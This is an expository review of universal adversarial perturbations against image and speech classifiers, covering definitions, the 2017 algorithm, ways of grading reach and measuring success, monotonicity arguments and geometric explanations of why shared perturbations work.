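# Graded universality in adversarial attacks: how success falls as one perturbation must fool more inputs or classes

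## What a universal perturbation is and how its reach is graded

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed change that makes a machine-learning model give wrong answers on many different inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where it is a faint pattern that an attacker adds, pixel by pixel, to every picture. The same kind of attack works on models that recognise spoken words. The attacker does the hard computation once, in advance, and then only has to add the result to each input. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the physical example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds the same pattern to every image the camera takes.

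Depending on the experiment, a single perturbation may have to fool a model on eight pictures, on all pictures of dogs, or on nearly any photograph. Whether success falls as expected when the demands increase, and how steeply, depends partly on which demand increases and how one measures success, so both need careful definitions.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a one-second sound clip, and returns one label from a fixed list of k classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual arrangement in a neural network, where the last layer produces k numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and the label is the class with the largest number. Most of the tests use two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger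 photographs in 1,000.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifting a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, from "panda" to "gibbon". That shift matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a human viewer does not notice it.

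The direction of each shift comes from the gradient of the model's cost J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the cost. The method then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny shifts matter. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. With 100,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, shifting each input by only 0.007 changes the output by 7.

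"Small" needs a rule. The budget, usually written ε, is the largest size a perturbation may have, and a norm is a way of measuring that size. Take a picture of four pixels and the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0):

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that change, so it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4.

An L∞ budget of 4 would also permit (4, 4, 4, 4), because it limits how much each pixel changes, not how many pixels change. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes an L∞ budget of 10/255 as a popular choice for universal perturbations, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm measures human perception perfectly, so a budget is a convention for comparing attacks and does not guarantee that the change is invisible.

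An untargeted attack succeeds if the panda gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the panda gets the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives slightly different formulas for the two. The untargeted attack steps up the gradient of the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attack steps down the gradient of the loss for the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not comparable.

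### The 2017 definition and its algorithm

The panda perturbation is image-specific. It is not expected to work on a photograph of a bus, so the attacker has to run a new optimisation for each image. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call this "per-instance generation" in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation could serve for all natural images. They presented the paper at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017, and their definition usually goes by that year. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x, and let μ be the distribution from which images come. A perturbation v is universal if it meets two conditions:

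‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The first condition is the budget, written ξ instead of ε. The second sets how often the perturbation must work: with δ = 0.2, it must change the label of at least 80% of images. Nobody can test every natural image, so researchers estimate this probability by the fooling rate, the share of images in a finite collection whose label changes. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in models, still uses the same two conditions eight years after that conference.

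The second condition compares the classifier's new answer with its earlier one, not with the true label. So if the network mistakes a wolf for a husky and the perturbation changes the answer to "wolf", the attack still counts as a success.

For targeted attacks, the condition becomes f(x + v) = t, with one target t for all inputs. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) requires this on a "sufficiently large" set of inputs. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack success rate as the probability that a perturbed input receives the label t. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, this rate is about 10% even with no perturbation, because one input in ten already belongs to class t.

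To find a universal perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build it up from image-specific ones:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set X of images.
2. Take an image from X and check whether v already changes its label. If so, go on to the next image.
3. If not, find the smallest extra push, in ordinary length, that carries the image plus v across the nearest boundary between two labels.
4. Add that push to v.
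5. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest vector that stays within it. Under L2 this shrinks the whole vector; under L∞ it trims only the pixels that are over the limit.
6. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on X. If it is still below 1 − δ, go through the images again.

Step 3 has no exact solution for a deep network, so the algorithm uses DeepFool, an earlier image-specific attack. DeepFool treats the boundaries near the image as flat, steps towards the closest one, and repeats until the label changes.

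Step 5 can make a perturbation fool fewer images, as a toy case with two-pixel images shows. Suppose image A changes label once its first pixel rises by 1, and image B once its second pixel rises by 1. The algorithm first finds (1, 0), which fools A, then adds (0, 1) to fool B, giving v = (1, 1), of length 1.41. With an L2 budget of 1.5, v fools both. With a budget of 1.2, step 5 shrinks v to (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither, although (1, 0) was within budget and fooled A. Another pass would not help here. A low fooling rate can therefore reflect the search as well as the classifier, and the rates this algorithm reaches are lower bounds on what an attacker could do. The algorithm also does not look for the smallest universal perturbation. Shuffling the images leads to a different v, and five such perturbations for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another, with normalised inner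 products of at most 0.1.

For their ImageNet test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten per class on average, and added them to 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used. They had full access to each network (a white-box setting). Pixel values here run from 0 to 255, so the L∞ budget of 10 is the 10/255 that later became customary. The L2 budget of 2,000 is about 4% of an average image's L2 norm.

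| Network | L∞ ≤ 10, images used | L∞ ≤ 10, held-out images | L2 ≤ 2,000, images used | L2 ≤ 2,000, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

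Surprisingly, the held-out rates are never more than 2.4 points below the rates on the 10,000 images used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations exploit something about the networks and don't just fit those images. Which network looks weakest depends on the norm. VGG-F has the highest held-out rate under L∞, and VGG-16 has the highest under L2.

The algorithm does not specify a target label, but most perturbed images received one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these dominant labels and suspect that they occupy large regions of image space. A perturbation's dominant class is the single label it causes most inputs to receive.

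These figures are early. Later attacks mostly drop the image-by-image construction and adjust v directly, by gradient steps on the average loss over a batch of images. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the best rate rose from 77.8% to 96.4% on VGG-19 and from 84.0% to 90.2% on ResNet-152 by 2021.

### Three scales of universality

The definition allows δ to be any number between 0 and 1, so at δ = 0.99 a perturbation that fools one image in a hundred would qualify as universal. Few people would call it that, but it is hard to say where the word starts to apply. Park and colleagues remark in a footnote that the success rate has "no natural cutoff" and that the matter depends on context. People commonly call the VGG-19 perturbation in the table universal, even though it leaves more than a fifth of images with their old label.

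So the fraction of inputs that the perturbation must fool is one scale on which universality comes in degrees. Researchers have used two others.

A perturbation's reach can be graded by **K, the number of inputs that share it**. Park and colleagues call the images from which they compute a perturbation the base set, and K is the size of that set. At K = 1 the perturbation is image-specific, and as K grows it approaches a fully universal one. Mummadi and colleagues call the same idea "sharedness". During training they split each batch of images into groups and compute one perturbation per group, so a batch of 128 with a sharedness of 8 yields 16 perturbations. They point out that perturbations computed on small groups overfit, so one that works on its own eight images may not work on a ninth.

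K counts the images used to compute a perturbation and doesn't measure how far the perturbation reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of held-out images with a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class. Some attacks use no images, so K is zero, yet they aim to fool images from every class. Fast Feature Fool, which needs only the network, reached a fooling rate of 47.1% on VGG-16 in the survey's comparison.

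**The number of classes that the perturbation covers, N.** This scale comes from Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, who worked with a model that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes: ten command words such as "yes" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". They define N-class universality as the requirement that one perturbation fool inputs from N of the model's k classes, with 1 ≤ N ≤ k, and mark off three levels:

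| Level | Their name | Classes covered | In the 12-class speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-class universal | N = 1 | one class |
| 2 | Multiple-class universal | 1 < N < k | 2 to 11 classes |
| 3 | Fully universal | N = k | all 12 classes |

Level 3 is the older notion, a perturbation meant to work on inputs of any class. A 12-class model has 12 possible Level 1 attacks and one Level 3 attack, but 4,082 sets of classes fall under Level 2, from pairs up to all classes but one. On ImageNet, a Level 2 set can contain anywhere from 2 to 999 classes. A result for pairs is therefore weak evidence about Level 2 as a whole. In their own experiment, Vadillo and Santana found Level 1 considerably easier than the other two levels, but Level 3 not necessarily harder than Level 2.

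Level 1 has counterparts in image research, called class-wise perturbations. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) derives such perturbations directly from the network's weights, without any training images, so N = 1 and K = 0.

A perturbation that fools some classes does not necessarily spare the rest. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, look for perturbations that fool a chosen group of classes but leave predictions for all other classes unchanged, reasoning that a system that fails on everything soon attracts attention. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this is no longer a universal attack. The two goals also conflict. They found that a perturbation computed only from images of the chosen classes fooled the network on many images of the other classes too, so sparing those classes takes deliberate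 effort. Vadillo and Santana expect a Level 1 perturbation to work on one class but do not require it to spare the others.

Two perturbations with the same fooling rate can cover different numbers of classes, and which one covers more can depend on how coverage is defined. Suppose a model has ten classes and 100 test images of each. One perturbation changes the label of 50 images in every class. Another changes the label of all 100 images in five classes and of none in the other five. Both have a fooling rate of 50%. If covering a class means fooling at least half of its images, the first perturbation covers ten classes and the second covers five. If the threshold is 90%, the first covers none and the second still covers five. A count of classes therefore means little without a stated threshold, which the three levels do not specify.

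Something like the lopsided case occurs in practice. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation for a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird". In their overall figures for that kind of network, one universal perturbation cut accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, but an average this low can hide a class that the perturbation barely affects. The ten classes are equally large, so if birds kept an accuracy of around 95%, they alone supplied nine or ten of the remaining 21 points. Birds are not especially hard to attack, since accuracy dropped to about 10% or below in all ten classes when Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each. They think some imbalance was to be expected, because a universal perturbation carries the features of one particular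 class. If that class was "bird" here, the perturbation would have pushed pictures of birds towards their correct label, though the experiment does not settle this.

### Three measures of feasibility

The most common way to measure how much harder an attack gets as its reach grows is to fix the perturbation budget, for example at ε = 10/255, and compare fooling rates. This is easy to compute but can mislead when the budget is very large or very small. With a large budget, attacks on one class and on all classes might both succeed nearly every time, and with a tiny budget both would fail, so in either case the comparison would show no decline.

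The alternative is to fix the success rate and find the budget needed to reach it. Mummadi and colleagues define universal robustness as the smallest L∞ budget at which a single perturbation raises the error rate to a set level. (They call that level δ, so a higher δ means a harder goal for the attacker, whereas in the 2017 definition it means an easier one.) They estimate this budget by binary search between 0 and 255. If they find a perturbation of the size being tested that reaches the error rate, they continue in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the answer to about a quarter of one brightness step. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a budget of 14.9 out of 255 was enough for an error rate of 75%. The true minimum could be lower, since a better search for perturbations might succeed with less. This measure doesn't saturate the way a fooling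 rate does, but it requires many attacks instead of one.

Success on held-out inputs is separate from either. A perturbation may fool all K images used to compute it but hardly any others. The table above shows almost no gap between success on those images and success on new ones for K = 10,000, but for K = 8 the gap is likely to be large. A study that varies K therefore needs to measure both, since they may well move in opposite directions as K grows. A further test is whether the perturbation fools networks other than the one under attack, which universal perturbations do in part.

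Researchers count success in different ways, even with the same perturbation budget and images. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A perturbation changes its predictions for 50 of those 80 images and for 10 of the other 20, and 4 of those 10 become correct.

| Way of counting | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images whose label changes | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 60% |
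| Share of initially correct images whose label changes | Vadillo and Santana | 62.5% |
| Error rate under the perturbation | Mummadi and colleagues | 66% |
| Fall in accuracy | Zhang and colleagues, in *CD-UAP* | 46 points |

The spread is widest where the classifier is inaccurate even before the attack, and accuracy often differs a lot between classes. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two experiments may come entirely from different ways of counting, so it is safer to compare results within a single experiment, where the way of counting stays the same while the reach of the perturbation changes.

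## What the definitions alone imply about the decline

The definitions alone imply that success cannot rise, on average, as one perturbation has to fool more inputs or more classes, provided the attacker always finds the best perturbation within a fixed budget. The proofs assume nothing about how the classifier works, so they hold for speech models as well as image networks. They don't establish how steep the decline is, and it could be zero.

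### Expected, universal and adversarial risk

Mummadi and colleagues compare three risks, where a risk is the model's average loss over all inputs. Let L(x, y) be the loss on input x with correct label y, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over inputs.

| Risk | Definition | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[ L(x, y) ] | nothing |
| Universal | max over v in S of E[ L(x + v, y) ] | chooses one v for all inputs |
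| Adversarial | E[ max over v in S of L(x + v, y) ] | chooses a new v for each input |

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the three risks are error rates. If L is instead 1 whenever the label changes, universal risk is the highest fooling rate that a single perturbation in S can reach, and expected risk is zero.

The three always come in the same order:

expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk

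The first inequality holds because S includes the zero perturbation, so the attacker can always do nothing. For the second, let v be the best universal perturbation. An attacker who chooses separately for each input can match the universal attacker by using v every time, and gains on any input where another perturbation works better.

Adversarial risk can be much higher than universal risk. Suppose a model can be fooled on each of two images, but only by different perturbations. Adversarial risk is then 100% and universal risk is 50%. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use this situation to explain why checking images one at a time for safety is too pessimistic. Both images fail their own check, so the check cannot show that no single perturbation fools the model on both.

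The two risks correspond to two claims that are easy to confuse. For image-specific attacks, the claim is that for every input, some perturbation fools the model, while for universal attacks it is that a single perturbation fools the model on most inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) calls the first claim "universal vulnerability", but notes that its quantifiers are in the opposite order from those for universal perturbations. A test in which every sampled image has its own successful attack supports only the first claim.

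### Sharing a perturbation among more inputs

Between one perturbation per input and one for everything lie groups of inputs that share. Let R(s) be the risk when each group of s inputs gets the perturbation that is best for that group, and let d be the size of the whole batch. Mummadi and colleagues derive this chain, with s doubling at each step:

adversarial risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ R(8) ≥ … ≥ R(d) ≥ universal risk

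To see why R(2) ≥ R(4), take four images that share a perturbation v and split them into two pairs. Give v to both pairs, and the loss is the same as before. Now let each pair switch to something that suits it better, if such a thing exists. The loss can only go up. The same step splits any group of 2s inputs into two groups of s. (Mummadi and colleagues use the chain to justify training on shared perturbations.)

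The proof needs a search that comes close enough to the best perturbation, and it needs every larger group to be the union of two smaller ones. Without the second condition, the result can fail. Suppose only perturbation a can fool four of eight images, and only perturbation b can fool the other four. If each pair contains one image of each kind, the best perturbation for a pair fools one of the two, so success is 50%. If each group of four then contains images of only one kind, success rises to 100%. An experimenter who sorts images by class for one group size and shuffles them for another could produce a rise of this kind.

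Random sampling avoids the problem and also fills in the group sizes between the doublings. The result comes from operations research. *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) studies decisions made before a random outcome is known, such as where a freight company should position its vehicles before the day's orders arrive. The plan corresponds to the perturbation, and the days correspond to the inputs. A plan optimised for a sample of K days looks better than it is, because it benefits from "inside information" about those days. With K = 1, the planner knows the day's orders in advance, just as an image-specific attacker knows the image.

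Mak and colleagues minimise costs, so their inequalities have to be turned round for an attacker, who maximises loss. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) gives the result in that form. Let V(K) be the best average loss that one shared perturbation can reach on K randomly drawn inputs, averaged over all possible draws. Then:

V(K) ≥ V(K + 1) ≥ universal risk

For the first inequality, suppose v is the best perturbation for K + 1 randomly drawn inputs. Its average loss on all of them equals the mean of its average losses on the K + 1 subsets of size K, since each input appears in exactly K of those subsets. On each subset, v's average loss cannot exceed that of the subset's own best perturbation, which has mean V(K) over draws. So V(K + 1) cannot exceed V(K). The loss doesn't have to be smooth or convex. Because the inequality concerns averages over draws, a single experiment with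 eight hard-to-attack images could still show less success than one with sixteen.

In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) prove a related result for a fixed set of images. Attacking each equal-sized batch of a dataset with its own best perturbation fools at least as many inputs as attacking the whole dataset with one perturbation. Proving a limit directly for an entire test set is infeasible, but it is manageable for batches of five, and the limit for the batches also holds for the whole set. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist universal attacks, Xu and Singh guaranteed an average accuracy of 66.98% at ε = 2/255, so no single perturbation within that budget can make the network misclassify more than about 33% of the test images.

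Accounting for the shared perturbation makes such guarantees stronger, but sometimes only slightly. On a small network for handwritten digits, Banerjee and Singh could guarantee 84.0% accuracy when they analysed each image alone and 89.0% when groups of 20 had to share a perturbation. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, with groups of ten, the guarantee rose only from 24.0% to 25.0%. Each figure is a lower bound that may be well below the true accuracy, so the difference between them does not measure the true gap between adversarial and universal risk.

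The method does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes branch and bound, which splits a hard proof into easier cases, as well studied for single inputs but "much underexplored" for properties that link several inputs. The evidence for large networks therefore comes from attacks, which give only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

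### From inputs to classes

The leave-one-out step works for classes as well. For a set T of N classes, let best(T) be the highest success that any one perturbation in the budget can reach on T, where success is the fooling rate in each class, averaged over the classes. Let M(N) be the mean of best(T) over all possible sets of N classes out of the model's k. Then M(N + 1) ≤ M(N), for the following reason:

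1. Take any set T of N + 1 classes and its best perturbation v.
2. Leave out each class in turn and average v's success over the other N. The mean of these N + 1 averages is best(T).
3. Each average is at most the best success for that smaller set, because v is one of the perturbations available there. So best(T) is at most the mean of the N + 1 smaller sets' best values.
4. Average over every T. Each set of N classes turns up k − N times, once for every class that could join it. All the smaller sets therefore count equally, and their mean is M(N).

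Here is an example with three classes, in which the attacker has only three perturbations to choose from:

| Perturbation | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For each set of classes, the attacker picks the perturbation with the highest average:

| Classes to fool | Best choice | Success | Mean for this N |
|---|---|---|---|
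| A | p | 0.90 | |
| B | q | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | q | 0.60 | |
| A and B | p | 0.70 | |
| A and C | p | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B and C | q | 0.75 | |
| A, B and C | q | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The means fall from 0.80 to 0.65 to 0.57, as the theorem requires. But the pair A and C reaches only 0.50, less than all three classes together, because a perturbation that works on either class does little to the other. Adding B raises the average because q fools 90% of B. The theorem covers the mean over all pairs, so a particular pair can be harder to fool than the full set. Vadillo and Santana's finding that Level 3 was not necessarily harder than Level 2 is therefore consistent with it.

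The averages have to give every class the same weight. Suppose a test set holds 90 inputs of one class and 10 of another, and the only available perturbation fools all of the first and none of the second. Mean success for single classes is 50%. Pooling the inputs gives 90% success on both classes together, so success appears to rise as N goes from 1 to 2.

The result is stronger under a stricter measure of success, the lowest fooling rate among the chosen classes. Adding a class to a set can then never raise the best score, because the new class can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. This holds for every set, without averaging over subsets. In the example, perturbation r, which was never the best choice before, is now the best both for A and C and for all three classes. It scores 0.3 in each case, so the full set is no longer easier than the pair. Whether a set can be harder than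 a larger set that contains it therefore depends on whether the measure lets high success in one class make up for low success in another.

### What the argument leaves open

The inequalities establish the direction of the change in success as N grows, but not its rate. An attacker can always reuse the perturbation for the easiest class in a set, so M(N) is at least M(1)/N, but this bound is weak. In a 12-class model where every single-class attack succeeds completely, the definitions allow the best perturbation for all 12 classes to score anywhere from 8.3% to 100%. The low end occurs if the perturbation that fools each class does nothing to the others, and the high end occurs if one perturbation fools them all.

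The comparison also requires the same budget and norm throughout. The proof reuses v for the smaller set, so if the budget is larger for 12 classes than for one, v may exceed the single-class budget.

An imperfect search can make success appear to rise as classes are added. If, in the example, the search gets stuck on r for each single class but finds q for all three, measured success rises from 0.50 for single classes to 0.57 for the full set. An experimenter can guard against this with little extra compute by testing the perturbation found for a large set on each of its subsets and keeping it wherever it outperforms the one found for that subset. If success measured on the same inputs still rises after every subset has been tested this way, with equal budgets and equal class weights, there is a mistake in the experiment.

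Even a perfect search can miss the perturbation that fools the most inputs, because attackers usually maximise a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes. Mummadi and colleagues point out that inputs then "compete" for the shared perturbation. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation lowers that probability to 0.001 on one image and leaves it at 0.9 on another, for an average loss of about 3.5. A second perturbation lowers the probability to 0.2 on both images, which is enough to change both labels, but its average loss is only 1.6. Maximising the average loss therefore selects the first perturbation, which fools one image instead of two. To prevent this, Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss at the value it takes when the probability reaches 0.2. Without a cap, the average loss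 still obeys the inequalities, but the fooling rate may not.

Success on held-out inputs can move the other way. A perturbation computed from K inputs cannot, in expectation, do better on new inputs than the best universal perturbation, which gives limits on both sides:

mean success on held-out inputs ≤ best universal success ≤ mean best success on the K inputs used

As K grows, the right-hand side falls or stays level. The left-hand side doesn't have to, and may well rise as overfitting eases. Mak and colleagues use bounds like these to judge how far a plan is from the best possible one. The two sides may converge slowly. In the numerical experiments of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), the over-optimism of the sample optimum often shrank slowly and could still be substantial in large samples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found only a small gap on ImageNet, but their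 search was not exact, so the true best value may be higher than their rates on either the images used in the search or new ones.

Finally, the argument fails if the attacker must also avoid fooling the other classes, because an attack on more classes has fewer to avoid. Suppose the attacker in the example may fool at most 20% of any class outside the chosen set. No perturbation then qualifies for a single class, but p still qualifies for A and B, and q for B and C. Mean success is 0 for single classes, 0.48 for pairs and 0.57 for all three, so it rises with the number of classes instead of falling.

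## Geometric explanations of why success falls and where it stops falling

Success falls more slowly when a perturbation that fools the classifier on one input also tends to fool it on others. Researchers have tried to explain when this happens mainly through the geometry of decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the classifier's label changes.

### A linear illustration

A simple calculation illustrates why a perturbation becomes less effective as more inputs share it, and why this decline can level off. It does not model any real network. Suppose that each of K inputs has a most harmful direction, given by the unit vector uᵢ, and that a perturbation v pushes input i towards its boundary by uᵢ · v. Suppose also that every pair of these directions has the same cosine similarity ρ, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

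With an L2 budget of ε, an image-specific perturbation points along uᵢ and gives a push of ε. The shared perturbation with the largest average push points along the sum of the K directions. The squared length of that sum is K + K(K − 1)ρ, because each direction contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. The average push is ε times the length of the sum, divided by K. Sharing therefore keeps this fraction of the image-specific effect:

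√((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

| Inputs sharing (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Limit for large K | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

As K grows, the fraction levels off at √ρ, so a similarity of only 0.1 preserves nearly a third of the effect however many inputs share the perturbation. That similarity would not arise by chance, because a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude.

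The plateau occurs because each uᵢ is the sum of a part shared by all the inputs, of length √ρ, and a separate part orthogonal to the shared part and to the other inputs' separate parts. As K grows, the separate parts average out and the shared part remains.

The fooling rate depends on how the push compares with each input's distance from its boundary. If all the inputs are equally far from their boundaries, success in this model is all or nothing. At ρ = 0.1, a budget of three times that distance lets one perturbation fool 64 inputs but not 1,000, while a budget of 3.2 times the distance is enough for any number. Real inputs lie at different distances, so their fooling rate would fall gradually as the number of inputs grows.

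### Boundaries that face the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) measured how alike these directions are in a real network. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is at right angles to the nearby boundary, so we can use its direction to find which way the boundary faces. If boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool an image. On ImageNet, that noise has an L2 norm of about 20,000, ten times the norm that was enough for a universal perturbation.

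"Universal adversarial perturbations" collected the boundary directions for many images on CaffeNet into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the directions concentrate along each of a series of perpendicular axes. The values decline slowly for random directions but dropped quickly for CaffeNet, so relatively few axes captured most of the directions. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 axes fooled nearly 38% of new images. A random vector of the same norm from the whole image space fooled 10%, and the perturbation from the paper's algorithm fooled about 85%. The subspace therefore explains part of a universal perturbation's success, but the choice of direction within it matters at least as much.

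Singular values also don't depend on the signs of the boundary directions. If half the directions point one way along an axis and half point the opposite way, the singular values are the same as if they all pointed the same way, but a perturbation along that axis pushes half of the images away from their boundaries. Such cancelling may have occurred in the same experiments, where the sum of image-specific perturbations, which is close to what the linear illustration suggests, fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation at a comparable norm.

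*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) states the subspace account as a theorem. It assumes that the boundary near each image is flat and at distance 1, and that the directions perpendicular to these boundaries lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Under these assumptions, some vector v of length at most √(2.718m)/δ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs when it is either added to or subtracted from each one. The proof draws v at random from the subspace and shows that it is seldom almost parallel to a given boundary. The required length grows with √m, whereas for random noise it grows with the square root of the number of input values, which is usually far larger than m.

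The theorem allows either adding or subtracting v, so it guarantees only that the better of v and −v fools half of that share. A linear classifier with two equally common classes shows why. It has a single flat boundary, so all the harmful directions lie on one line, but inputs of class A need a push one way and inputs of class B need a push the other way. One perturbation can fool everything in A or everything in B, but not both. Widening the attack from one class to two therefore halves its success rate, even though the geometry is highly regular.

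### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the flat-boundary model too weak for deep networks. The subspace of boundary directions typically has more dimensions than the network has classes, and the theorem then allows perturbations much larger than those that work in practice. They therefore added positive curvature to the model. A positively curved boundary bends around the image like the wall of a round room, so moving sideways in either direction soon reaches it, whereas moving parallel to a flat boundary never does.

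Their second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, near almost every image, the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ along most directions. A single vector, with no choice of sign, then fools at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, less a small allowance for directions that are not curved enough. Its length is at most:

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

For m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the flat theorem gives a bound of 165 times the distance to the boundary. With κ = 0.1 (a circle whose radius is ten times that distance), the curved theorem gives a bound of 5.6 times the distance. Both are upper limits, so the true minimum may be much lower in either case.

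They tested the idea on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. From 100 training images they computed the directions along which the boundary was most curved on average, and found that the boundary was also positively curved along these directions near held-out images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of held-out images at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm fooled about as many but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary directions did not reach such rates. The algorithm does not use curvature, yet its perturbations also lay along strongly curved directions, both on LeNet and on CaffeNet.

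*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easy an input is to fool depends on its distance to the decision boundary, and that a curved boundary need not be closer than a flat one. Curvature alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable, although in neural networks the curved directions and the vulnerable ones seem to coincide.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) offer a possible reason in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. For each class, they found the directions along which the boundary between that class and the rest curves most. Steps either way along such a direction raised the class's score on most images, and the score rose in much the same way from image to image. On one CIFAR-10 network, a small step caused a deer to be classified as a frog. Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. In many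 cases, a relatively small number of these components was enough for the networks to classify about as accurately as before.

If so, the directions are shared because the network relies on them to classify. A classifier that recognises frogs in many photographs must respond to the same evidence in all of them, and an attacker can supply that evidence. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must also reduce its accuracy.

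### Singular vectors and gradient moments

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, study a network's hidden layers instead of its boundaries. A small perturbation v changes a layer's output by approximately J(x)v, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of the layer's rates of change at image x. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix and look for the v within the budget that changes the layer's output most over the whole batch. This v is a generalised singular vector of the stacked matrix. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would need about 30 terabytes, so they compute v by repeated multiplication without ever storing the full matrix. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on the number of pixels changed.

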